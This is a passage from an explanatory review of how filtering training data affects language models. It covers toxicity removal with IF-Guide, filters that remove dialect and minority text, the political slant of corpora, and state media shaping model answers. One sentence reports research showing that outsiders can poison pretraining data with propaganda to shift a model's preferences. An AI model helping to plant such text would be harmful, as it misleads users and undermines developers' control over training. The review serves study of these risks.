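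The standard method worked badly. Removing the most influential half of the documents lowered the toxicity of a 160-million-parameter model by only 33%, and the model became clearly worse at predicting text. Many influential documents simply contained common words and punctuation. Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the procedure:

1. They subtract a token's influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones, which largely cancels out words such as "the".
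2. They score each token separately and start with documents that contain many high-scoring tokens.
3. They select these tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
4. They reverse the training penalty for the selected tokens. The model minimises −Σ log *p* over ordinary tokens plus Σ log *p* over selected ones, where *p* is the probability it gives each token. Training thus makes the selected tokens less likely.

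They trained models on one billion tokens of web text and scored them with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. A different classifier looked for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and veiled insults. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is better when lower. These are the results for a model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
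|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 | 18.74 |
| Filtering toxic documents | 0.375 | 0.404 | 18.58 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 0.437 | 0.401 | 19.14 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 | 22.22 |

Coalson and colleagues replaced the filtered documents with clean text, so the second row shows the effect of removing toxic text without shrinking the corpus. IF-Guide reduced toxicity much further but raised perplexity by 19%. The fivefold reduction is probably an overestimate, because they also used Detoxify to select the toxic sentences for the influence calculation. The reduction was only 2.2-fold when measured with the other classifier, though this may also be because implicit toxicity is harder to remove.

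Fine-tuning finished base models with IF-Guide also cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. Finding the tokens takes a manageable amount of compute, since a model with 160 million parameters can score a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one GPU.

The treated models could still produce toxic language. When Coalson and colleagues shifted one model's activations against the direction that separated toxic from harmless prompts, its expected maximum toxicity rose to 1.0, so the model had apparently learned to suppress toxic language.

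### Filter early or correct later?

The arguments for filtering toxic text and for keeping it can both be right, because the first is based on what base models write and the second on what models write after correction. Coalson and colleagues could have tested the two together, but they applied later corrections only to untreated and IF-Guide models, not to filtered ones. The direct evidence that filtering makes correction harder therefore comes mainly from Li and colleagues' models of 1 billion parameters, and none of the models trained from scratch in these studies had more than 1.5 billion.

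Whether removing toxic text is the better choice may also depend on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can steer every answer. If it publishes the parameters, users can turn steering off, and the model trained on 4chan is then more toxic than the one trained without it.

In the closest 2026 test, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. Others were also trained on refusal examples and harmful material that a language model had rewritten with warnings, introduced from the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Before post-training, the safe-only model complied with harmful requests most often under ordinary text generation. Earlier exposure also made harmful and safe text easier to separate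 with a linear classifier, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation. But because the other models were also trained on refusals, the experiment doesn't show that knowledge of harmful text caused the improvement. It also measured compliance with harmful requests, not abusive language.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found the opposite for medicine. Models of 1.8 billion parameters trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. Medical questions may be easy to recognise from their unfamiliar vocabulary, whereas an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. Neither 2026 study measures whether models trained with unaltered toxic text are more or less abusive after post-training than models trained without it, so Li and colleagues' finding still needs a test at larger scale.

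## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Every filter removes some harmless text by mistake, and it may do so more often with one group's writing than another's. A filter meant to protect a minority from abuse can therefore make that minority's writing rarer in the corpus. These uneven errors can occur because a blocklist contains words that a group uses for itself, because a toxicity classifier labels harmless text in a dialect as abuse, or because a quality filter uses the style of well-known publications as the standard for good writing.

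### How unequal errors shrink a group's share

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are in a minority dialect and the rest are mainstream, and 3% of each group is toxic. A filter catches 90% of the toxic documents in each group. It also flags 2% of the harmless mainstream documents and 10% of the harmless dialect documents.

| | Mainstream | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 980,000 | 20,000 |
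| Toxic documents removed | 26,460 | 540 |
| Harmless documents removed | 19,012 | 1,940 |
| Share of documents removed | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| Documents left | 934,528 | 17,520 |

The dialect's share of the corpus falls from 2.00% to 1.84%, although its writers are no more abusive than anyone else. About 78% of the dialect documents that the filter removes are harmless, compared with 42% of the mainstream ones. A developer would probably miss this without measuring errors for each group separately, because the overall false positive rate is only 2.2%.

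### Words on a blocklist

The best-known audit of this kind is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which examines C4, the cleaned web corpus that Welbl and colleagues later filtered for toxicity. C4's creators had discarded every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. The paper compares C4 with a version rebuilt without this step. The blocklist had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

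Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations, with words such as "gay" and "bisexual", were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned races or ethnic groups. In a sample of removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

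They also estimated each document's dialect with a classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

However, most of the shortage of African American English in C4 comes from the sources of the text or from cleaning steps other than the blocklist. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier and found that the dialect made up 0.11% of documents without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. In the 12 corpora they examined, the dialect's share was never above 0.18%, and it was lowest, at 0.0009%, in a corpus that keeps only highly educational pages.

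### Dialect mistaken for abuse

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with these labels. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake harmless sentences in it for insults. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

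Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on web pages in African American English and in what they call White Mainstream English. They took equal numbers of each from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English pages lower average scores, so those pages are less likely to pass. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little African American English.

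The result is weaker than the count suggests. The dialect pages were about a third shorter than the others, and some filters may have penalised them for being short. The classifier that picked them also did poorly in a check by Deas and colleagues, who asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that it had assigned to the dialect. Among the texts it labelled with at least 90% confidence, the judges found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

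Dodge and colleagues' figure of 42% has the same weakness, since some of the "African American English" that the blocklist removed was probably spam. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to count 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving", and found that all of them were less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

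### Whose writing counts as good?

Quality filters remove far more text than blocklists do, and they usually keep text that resembles a sample of respected publications. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI used a classifier that separated Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a copy of this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles tended to score higher if they came from larger schools or from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

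Subject and style had large effects too. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Some of the difference between schools may therefore come from what their students choose to write about. The schools were also not a random sample, because they all used the same website template.

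When Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing (factuality ratings of news sources, grades on standardised tests and literary awards), they found that the scores matched none of them. A developer who wants true statements therefore can't assume that this kind of filter selects them. The researchers argue that any choice of texts as examples of good writing rests on a language ideology, a set of usually unspoken beliefs about what good language is. They think no corpus can avoid this, so developers should explain and justify their choice.

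Simple rules also remove more of some groups' writing than others'. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on one page from each of 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on the site. One set of 19 rules, first used for a model called Gopher, checks features such as length, repetition and the share of symbols. These rules removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers but 16% from counsellors, and 47% of pages from women's fashion sites but 19% from law sites. Removal rates varied much less between parts of the world, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

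Filters meant to keep English pages also removed some of them from countries where most people speak another language, partly because the filters treat each page as being in a single language. On fashion sites and online shops, the pages with low English scores were often lists of product names that had probably accompanied pictures. Removing these pages may be sensible, since a language model can learn little from them, but it leaves people who communicate mainly through images less represented in the corpus.

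### Who is mentioned in the text that remains

Filters can also remove text *about* a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers filter out harmful text. They list ten models or model families whose reports don't mention any such filtering, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Outsiders can therefore test only filters that someone has published.

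Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven published filters to their samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of known people each removed. The table shows five of the filters. "Post-colonial" refers to people from former colonies and to minorities with roots there.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist, mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
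| Blocklist of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

They conclude that filtering for harm makes women rarer in the data. Their numbers support this, but the quality filters have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. C4's blocklist would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the quality filter based on Reddit would raise it to 24.7%. Using both would probably raise women's share above that in the raw web pages.

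Part of the difference also comes from what the text is about. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of the group's five most common occupations in the data. The developer may have wanted to remove pornography. The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The one based on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters can make a model more toxic.

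In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to transgender people and to guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it. They ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 web pages. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men.

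These rates are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not of all sentences about each group. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, all for sexual words, and 100 of 1,000 about another, half of them for sexual words. A blocklist of sexual words would then have a rate of 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, despite flagging 1% of all sentences about the first and 5% of those about the second. The audit therefore shows that sexual words are an especially common reason for flagging text about transgender people, but not how much more of that text the filters remove overall. The slur blocklist and the toxicity classifier flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people.

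All three guardrails flagged the sentences about transgender people more often than the comparison sentences. For Meta's Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. If this also holds for ordinary conversations, guardrails could also block text about a group that is already rare in the training data.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The toxicity classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart. But 88.5% probably isn't a fair estimate of the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

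### Does the model get worse for the group?

None of these audits involved training a model on the filtered data. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of the blocklist, but they didn't test this. A group's share of the data could fall from 2.00% to 1.84% without any noticeable effect on the model. Removing text can even help a group if the text was hostile to it. For example, when Trhlik and colleagues deleted toxic sentences, their model became less stereotyped.

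Xu and colleagues applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured how well it then predicted harmless tweets. The tweets in African American English had the same content as those in White-aligned English, so a difference in subject can't explain any gap between the dialects. The model's predictions became worse for both dialects, but disproportionately so for African American English and for tweets that mentioned minorities. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. People who compared the model's continuations of 100 tweets also found a greater loss of quality when the tweet was in African American English.

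Only one of the four methods changes what the model learns from, by giving a finished model extra training on comments that people have labelled non-toxic. The other three steer or select the model's output, so testing them shows little about filtering. Welbl and colleagues ran the closest test of a pretraining filter, and also reported poorer coverage of writing by and about marginalised groups. Neither study tested quality filters, which remove the most text.

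The clearest case of a filter changing a model's output comes from image generation. In 2022, OpenAI described removing violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. To check the filters, the company trained two copies of an earlier image model with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

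OpenAI then counted words in the pictures' captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The company suggests that the original data showed women in sexualised pictures more often, and that its classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI's comparison of the two models is a retraining experiment, so it shows that filtering for one harm can strengthen a stereotype. OpenAI doesn't say how many images it compared, and the result may not apply to text.

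### What the remedies cost

OpenAI's answer was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining examples count for more in training. The company explains it with a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and doubling the training penalty for every dog picture restores the balance. To do this without choosing the groups by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data. Each picture's weight is

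*w* = *P*(unfiltered | picture) / *P*(filtered | picture).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a very accurate one would learn to recognise what the filter removes instead of finding the broad kinds of picture that have become rarer. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values, and further training with the weights brought the filtered model's output much closer to the unfiltered model's.

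Reweighting takes little compute, but it restores only the balance of the original data, in which most chief executives were already men, and it can't bring back what the filter deleted. In the worked example, each remaining dialect document would need a weight of about 1.09 to return the dialect to 2%, which would also amplify any peculiarities of those documents. These could be serious for African American English, because Deas and colleagues' judges thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Many seemed to be machine-made, and some were company advertisements that imitated the dialect.

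A developer could instead use a different threshold for each group. Suppose that, in the worked example, a more lenient threshold for dialect documents lowers the false positive rate from 10% to 2% but also lowers recall from 90% to 60%. The filter would then remove only 3.7% of the dialect documents, but it would leave 240 toxic ones instead of 60. The remaining dialect text would be about four times as likely to be toxic as the remaining mainstream text, so a model might learn to associate the dialect with abuse. The method also requires the developer to identify the dialect of every document, and the dialect classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was often wrong.

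Narrower filters avoid the need to sort people into groups. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures for DALL·E 3 and added specific filters for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. The card gives no figures for the effect. Dodge and colleagues recommend giving up blocklists for web text, but doing so would also let the sexual pages back in unless another filter caught them.

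Human reviewers can correct mistakes that depend on context, but reviewing a whole corpus is impractical. The filter in the worked example flags 4.8% of documents, which would be about 465 million of the 9.7 billion that Ettinger and colleagues had left after deduplication. If reviewers spent one minute on each flagged document and earned $22.50 an hour, the rate Deas and colleagues paid their judges, the review would cost about $175 million. Reviewers also disagree. The two students in the 2026 audit gave different answers for about 15% of the sentences.

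Labelling costs much less when people label only the examples most useful for improving the classifier. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2 by setting a very low threshold and asking people to check the pictures the classifier flagged, most of which were harmless. Even so, its final filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not break the company's rules. OpenAI accepted the loss because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. Better labels for text in a minority dialect would require people who know the dialect, which Xu and colleagues note can raise the cost.

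## Does the political slant of the data determine the slant of the model?

The open corpora that researchers have checked contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and many chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questions, so the data is a plausible cause. Experiments show that extra training on politically one-sided text can shift a model's answers. But post-training shifts them too, and nobody appears to have tested the most commonly proposed correction, balancing the corpus.

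### How much of the data takes a side

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the non-overlapping training corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

The researchers took large samples of each dataset, left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label every English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The instructions used the American meanings of "left" (Democratic or progressive) and "right" (Republican or conservative). They told the models to consider partisan wording (such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax"), policy positions, and what the text emphasised or left out. If only one model labelled a document as slanted, it counted as slanted.

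| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
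| Better and worse answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

More than 93% of the documents in every dataset were politically neutral. The post-training data contained less political text than the pre-training corpora, but that text was more one-sided. Some of this imbalance may come from counting ordinary politeness as left-leaning. The slanted example conversations were often about stereotypes, discrimination and gender roles, so a polite refusal to mock an ethnic group may have been classed as left-leaning.

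The classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 web documents, it found 81% and 89%. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than the table shows.

However, these tests don't show how many of the corpus documents that the classifier marked as slanted were really neutral. Neutral documents are so common that if the classifier marked even 2% of those in Dolma 3 as slanted, these mistakes would make up about a third of all the documents it marked as slanted.

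As a second check, Ceron and colleagues looked at documents from the 94 most visited American news outlets. Of these outlets, 74 (79%) lean left, and they supplied 80% to 86% of the documents, depending on the corpus. The corpora therefore roughly reproduce the political mix of popular American news sites.

### From documents to a stance score

Ceron and colleagues had a language model record whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, because counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents doesn't show which policies they favour. Four of the policies are more popular on the left: environmental protection, a larger welfare state, a liberal society (civil rights and equality) and an open foreign policy. The other four are more popular on the right: free markets, restraint in public spending, limits on migration, and law and order.

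For each policy, they calculated a stance score,

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* is the number that oppose it. If 300 documents are for a policy and 100 are against it, the score is (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. The score is 1 if every document with a position supports the policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if the two sides are equal. In the sample from The Pile, 1,061 documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives 0.54. For free markets, the numbers were 611 and 1,680, which gives −0.47. The score ignores how much text there is, since three documents for a policy and one against also give 0.5.

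They scored the models on the same policies with 239 statements from European voting questionnaires similar to the Wahl-O-Mat. One statement, for example, is about free childcare for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for the welfare state. Each model answered six versions of every statement, including a negated one, with 12 different instructions and 30 times per combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model whose answers consistently support a policy scores close to 1, and one whose answers are inconsistent scores close to 0.

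### What a correlation of 0.88 means

Ceron and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured the same policies as the data. They used Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. On average, *r* was 0.88 across seven pairs of a model and a dataset.

Five of the seven pairs involved versions of Olmo 3, and their coefficients were between 0.91 and 0.96. The coefficient for Falcon2 was 0.88. Pythia often failed to give a valid answer, and its coefficient of 0.66 was so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

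Each coefficient is based on only eight points, one for each policy, and they aren't independent. Suppose a corpus scores 0.5 on each of the left's four policies and −0.5 on each of the right's, while a model scores 0.2 and −0.2. The correlation is then 1, but this shows only that the corpus and the model both lean left. Scoring every policy so that a positive number always meant "left" would be a harder test, because a high correlation would then require the model to lean furthest left on the same issues as its data.

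The corpora are also so similar that we can't tell whether each model follows its own data. The stance scores of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches one dataset will tend to match the others. Ceron and colleagues call their results associative, not causal, and write that the results don't show that changing the data would change the model proportionally.

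Different developers filtered these datasets by different methods, yet the direction of the slant was the same on all eight policies. Ordinary curation therefore seems to leave that direction mostly unchanged. Filtering may have affected the strength of the slant, since the two least curated corpora, RefinedWeb and The Pile, differed clearly from Olmo 3's data on free markets and foreign policy. None of these pipelines was designed to balance politics, though, so the results don't show that a filter made for that purpose would fail.

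### A second comparison, on Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more specific questions. They took 32 cases from a survey that asked Americans whether they agreed with US Supreme Court decisions. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the survey, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the decision.

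For each case, the researchers searched five corpora for documents containing keywords such as "lethal injection". They had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the decision, from 1 to 5. They then compared the average rating with how often a model supported the decision in 30 answers. The answers of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with the ratings for Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with the opinions of the public as a whole, of Democrats or of Republicans.

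With 32 points instead of eight, this is a better test of whether a model's opinions follow its data from one issue to the next. But it also fails to connect each model to its own corpus. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, had significant correlations with Dolma and two other corpora. The document ratings were also rough, and their rank correlation with a person's ratings of a sample was 0.68.

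### Training on partisan text

Other researchers have changed the data instead of only measuring it. In an early experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two finished models further on partisan text. The models were GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which, like BERT, fills in hidden words. The researchers collected six corpora of similar size, covering left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit, and removed hateful posts. They then gave the models the political compass test, which converts responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative).

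Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, with Reddit text moving RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes.

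The slant also affected performance when Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false political claims. The left-leaning versions tended to be better at recognising hatred against black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones at recognising hatred against white people and men. Both groups were more likely to miss misinformation from news sources that shared their slant. The differences in hate-speech detection were often only one or two percentage points, but they appeared even though the researchers had removed hateful text from the training data.

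These models are small and old, and the test is crude. It measured RoBERTa's "opinion" by whether the model filled a gap in a sentence with a word such as "agree" or "oppose". The lasting finding is that one-sided but otherwise respectable text can shift a model's political answers.

### Training on a government's text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on text that a government had written or arranged. To check whether such text reaches training data, they first compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, with news articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from a state-approved app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular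 political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the wording. A filter that blocked official sites would therefore miss most of this text. Commercial models were probably trained on it too. When Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first half of phrases typical of state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word.

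To find out what such text does to a model, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese documents. This model had seen very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They made three versions:

- The first was trained on news articles that the government had scripted.
- The second was trained on articles from state-controlled media that the government had not scripted, matched to the first set by topic, year and length.
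- The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without those that matched state media.

All versions and the original model then received the same post-training in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen each version's answer about 50% of the time.

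After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but some changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy.

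The two comparison corpora also made answers more favourable, so government scripts can't account for the whole change. Chinese-language text may be more positive about China than English text, and some state influence probably remained in the ordinary web pages. The effect of the scripting is the difference between the first and second versions, since that comparison controls for topic and state ownership of the media. Scripted articles had the strongest effect, and the version trained on ordinary web pages still called China an autocracy.

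The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those that share written characters with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and it also appeared in English.

This is causal evidence that state media can slant a model, but the experiment differed from commercial training. The model was trained on the scripted articles last, and text used late in training probably has more effect. The researchers also adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1. Still, a model trained on the same articles among trillions of other tokens may change much less.

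Such text could also come from sources other than governments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders could plant text that reaches pretraining data and shifts a model's preferences.

### An audit of 37 countries

If state media slants commercial models, the models should describe a government more favourably in the language of its media than in English. Waight and colleagues found this for China. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question was asked in. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

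The researchers then extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic about each country's leaders and institutions, once in that language and once in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical.

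The pattern disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China, so it wasn't due to a generally more positive tone in some languages. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison.

The audit shows only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, citizens who fear punishment may avoid criticising the government online, which would make the available text more favourable to it even if state media had no effect. The method also leaves out languages spoken across many countries, such as Arabic and Spanish. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on the data best explains them all together.

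### What post-training adds

Several studies attribute political slant mainly to post-training rather than the corpus. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models from three families scored close to zero on political bias, while the post-trained versions were clearly further left. Adding text to the prompt did not move the post-trained models to the right of center. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also compared base and post-trained versions of three families, and concluded that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies their partisan pattern.

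*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports a similar result for attitudes to countries. Across seven model families, the base models were often much more neutral than the post-trained models. For six of the seven developers, post-training moved the answers in the direction associated with the developer's own country or region.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out a problem with all such comparisons. Base models often ignore the question or produce incoherent text, and this noise can hide an existing slant. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 80% of the answers that address the question, which gives a stance score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If half of its answers are instead random, split evenly between support and opposition, it supports the policy in only 65% of all answers and scores 0.3. Post-training that only taught it to answer questions would then double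 its measured slant.

The results for Olmo 3 partly fit this explanation. Ceron and colleagues found that the base model already leaned in the same direction as the post-trained versions, although its position was unclear on two of the eight policies. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model leaned. But the example conversations were also more one-sided than the corpora on five of the eight policies, so they could have strengthened the slant. The study can't separate the two effects, and it had data from every training stage for only one of its three model families, Olmo 3.

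Noise alone can't explain why models from different countries move in different directions. Either their developers' post-training differs, or the base models already had different preferences that were hidden by noise. A model's country of origin may matter more for some questions than others. Exler and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on how models answered a German party questionnaire. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) tested 60 political issues in English and Chinese. It found that a model's origin mattered more on American government and foreign policy, while the language of the prompt mattered more on issues related to China.

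Differences between languages don't settle the question either. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the most left-leaning answers in English, and more centrist or right-leaning ones in languages such as Turkish and Romanian. This could be because English web text leans further left or, if most post-training examples are in English, because post-training has its strongest effect in that language.

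The best evidence that a slant from the data can survive post-training comes from the experiment with Llama 2. Every version was post-trained on the same English example conversations, yet the versions trained on different Chinese text gave different answers. But those conversations weren't meant to change what the model said about China. A developer who deliberately trains a model to express other positions, or none, might override much of what it learned from the corpus.

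### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have removed or rebalanced partisan documents throughout a full pretraining run and then measured the model's slant. Ceron and colleagues list changing the training data as future work. The existing experiments add one-sided text to a finished model, so they don't show what would happen if a developer removed some of that text from the start. A model might learn the same positions from the documents that remain, just as Nadkarni and colleagues' models still learned many facts without the documents that stated them most directly.

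One obstacle is the computing time needed to label the data. The two models that Ceron and colleagues used as a classifier took about 24 hours to label 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had left after deduplication would take 2.3 million processor-hours. Smaller classifiers are much faster, but the ones Ceron's team tried performed poorly. Retraining from a checkpoint would reduce the labelling, because researchers would only have to label the stretch of data they planned to change.

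A balanced corpus would also be hard to produce. In the sample from Dolma 3, the classifier marked 18,196 documents as left-leaning and 10,260 as right-leaning. A developer could make the two numbers equal by deleting 7,936 of the left-leaning documents, or 1.7% of the sample. But the documents that the classifier missed would stay in the corpus, and more of those would be left-leaning than right-leaning. If every label was correct and the classifier missed documents at the rates measured on web pages, there would still be 1.26 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. At the rates measured on news articles, there would be 1.67, close to the 1.77 that the classifier counted before the deletion.

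Even equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents wouldn't balance the text on each issue. Left-leaning documents were more often about renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights, while right-leaning ones were more often about taxes, gun laws and Christianity. Deleting left-leaning documents at random would therefore remove more information about housing than about guns, and could leave the arguments on either subject as one-sided as before.

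## Does removing falsehoods and unwanted facts make a model more truthful?

Removing false claims from the training data should make a model more truthful, as long as the true ones stay in. But a model that lacks a fact usually produces a plausible answer anyway, so removing true claims tends to make it less truthful. The evidence for this second effect is stronger because the main filtering experiments removed scientific and medical text, not errors.

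### Deletion and correction

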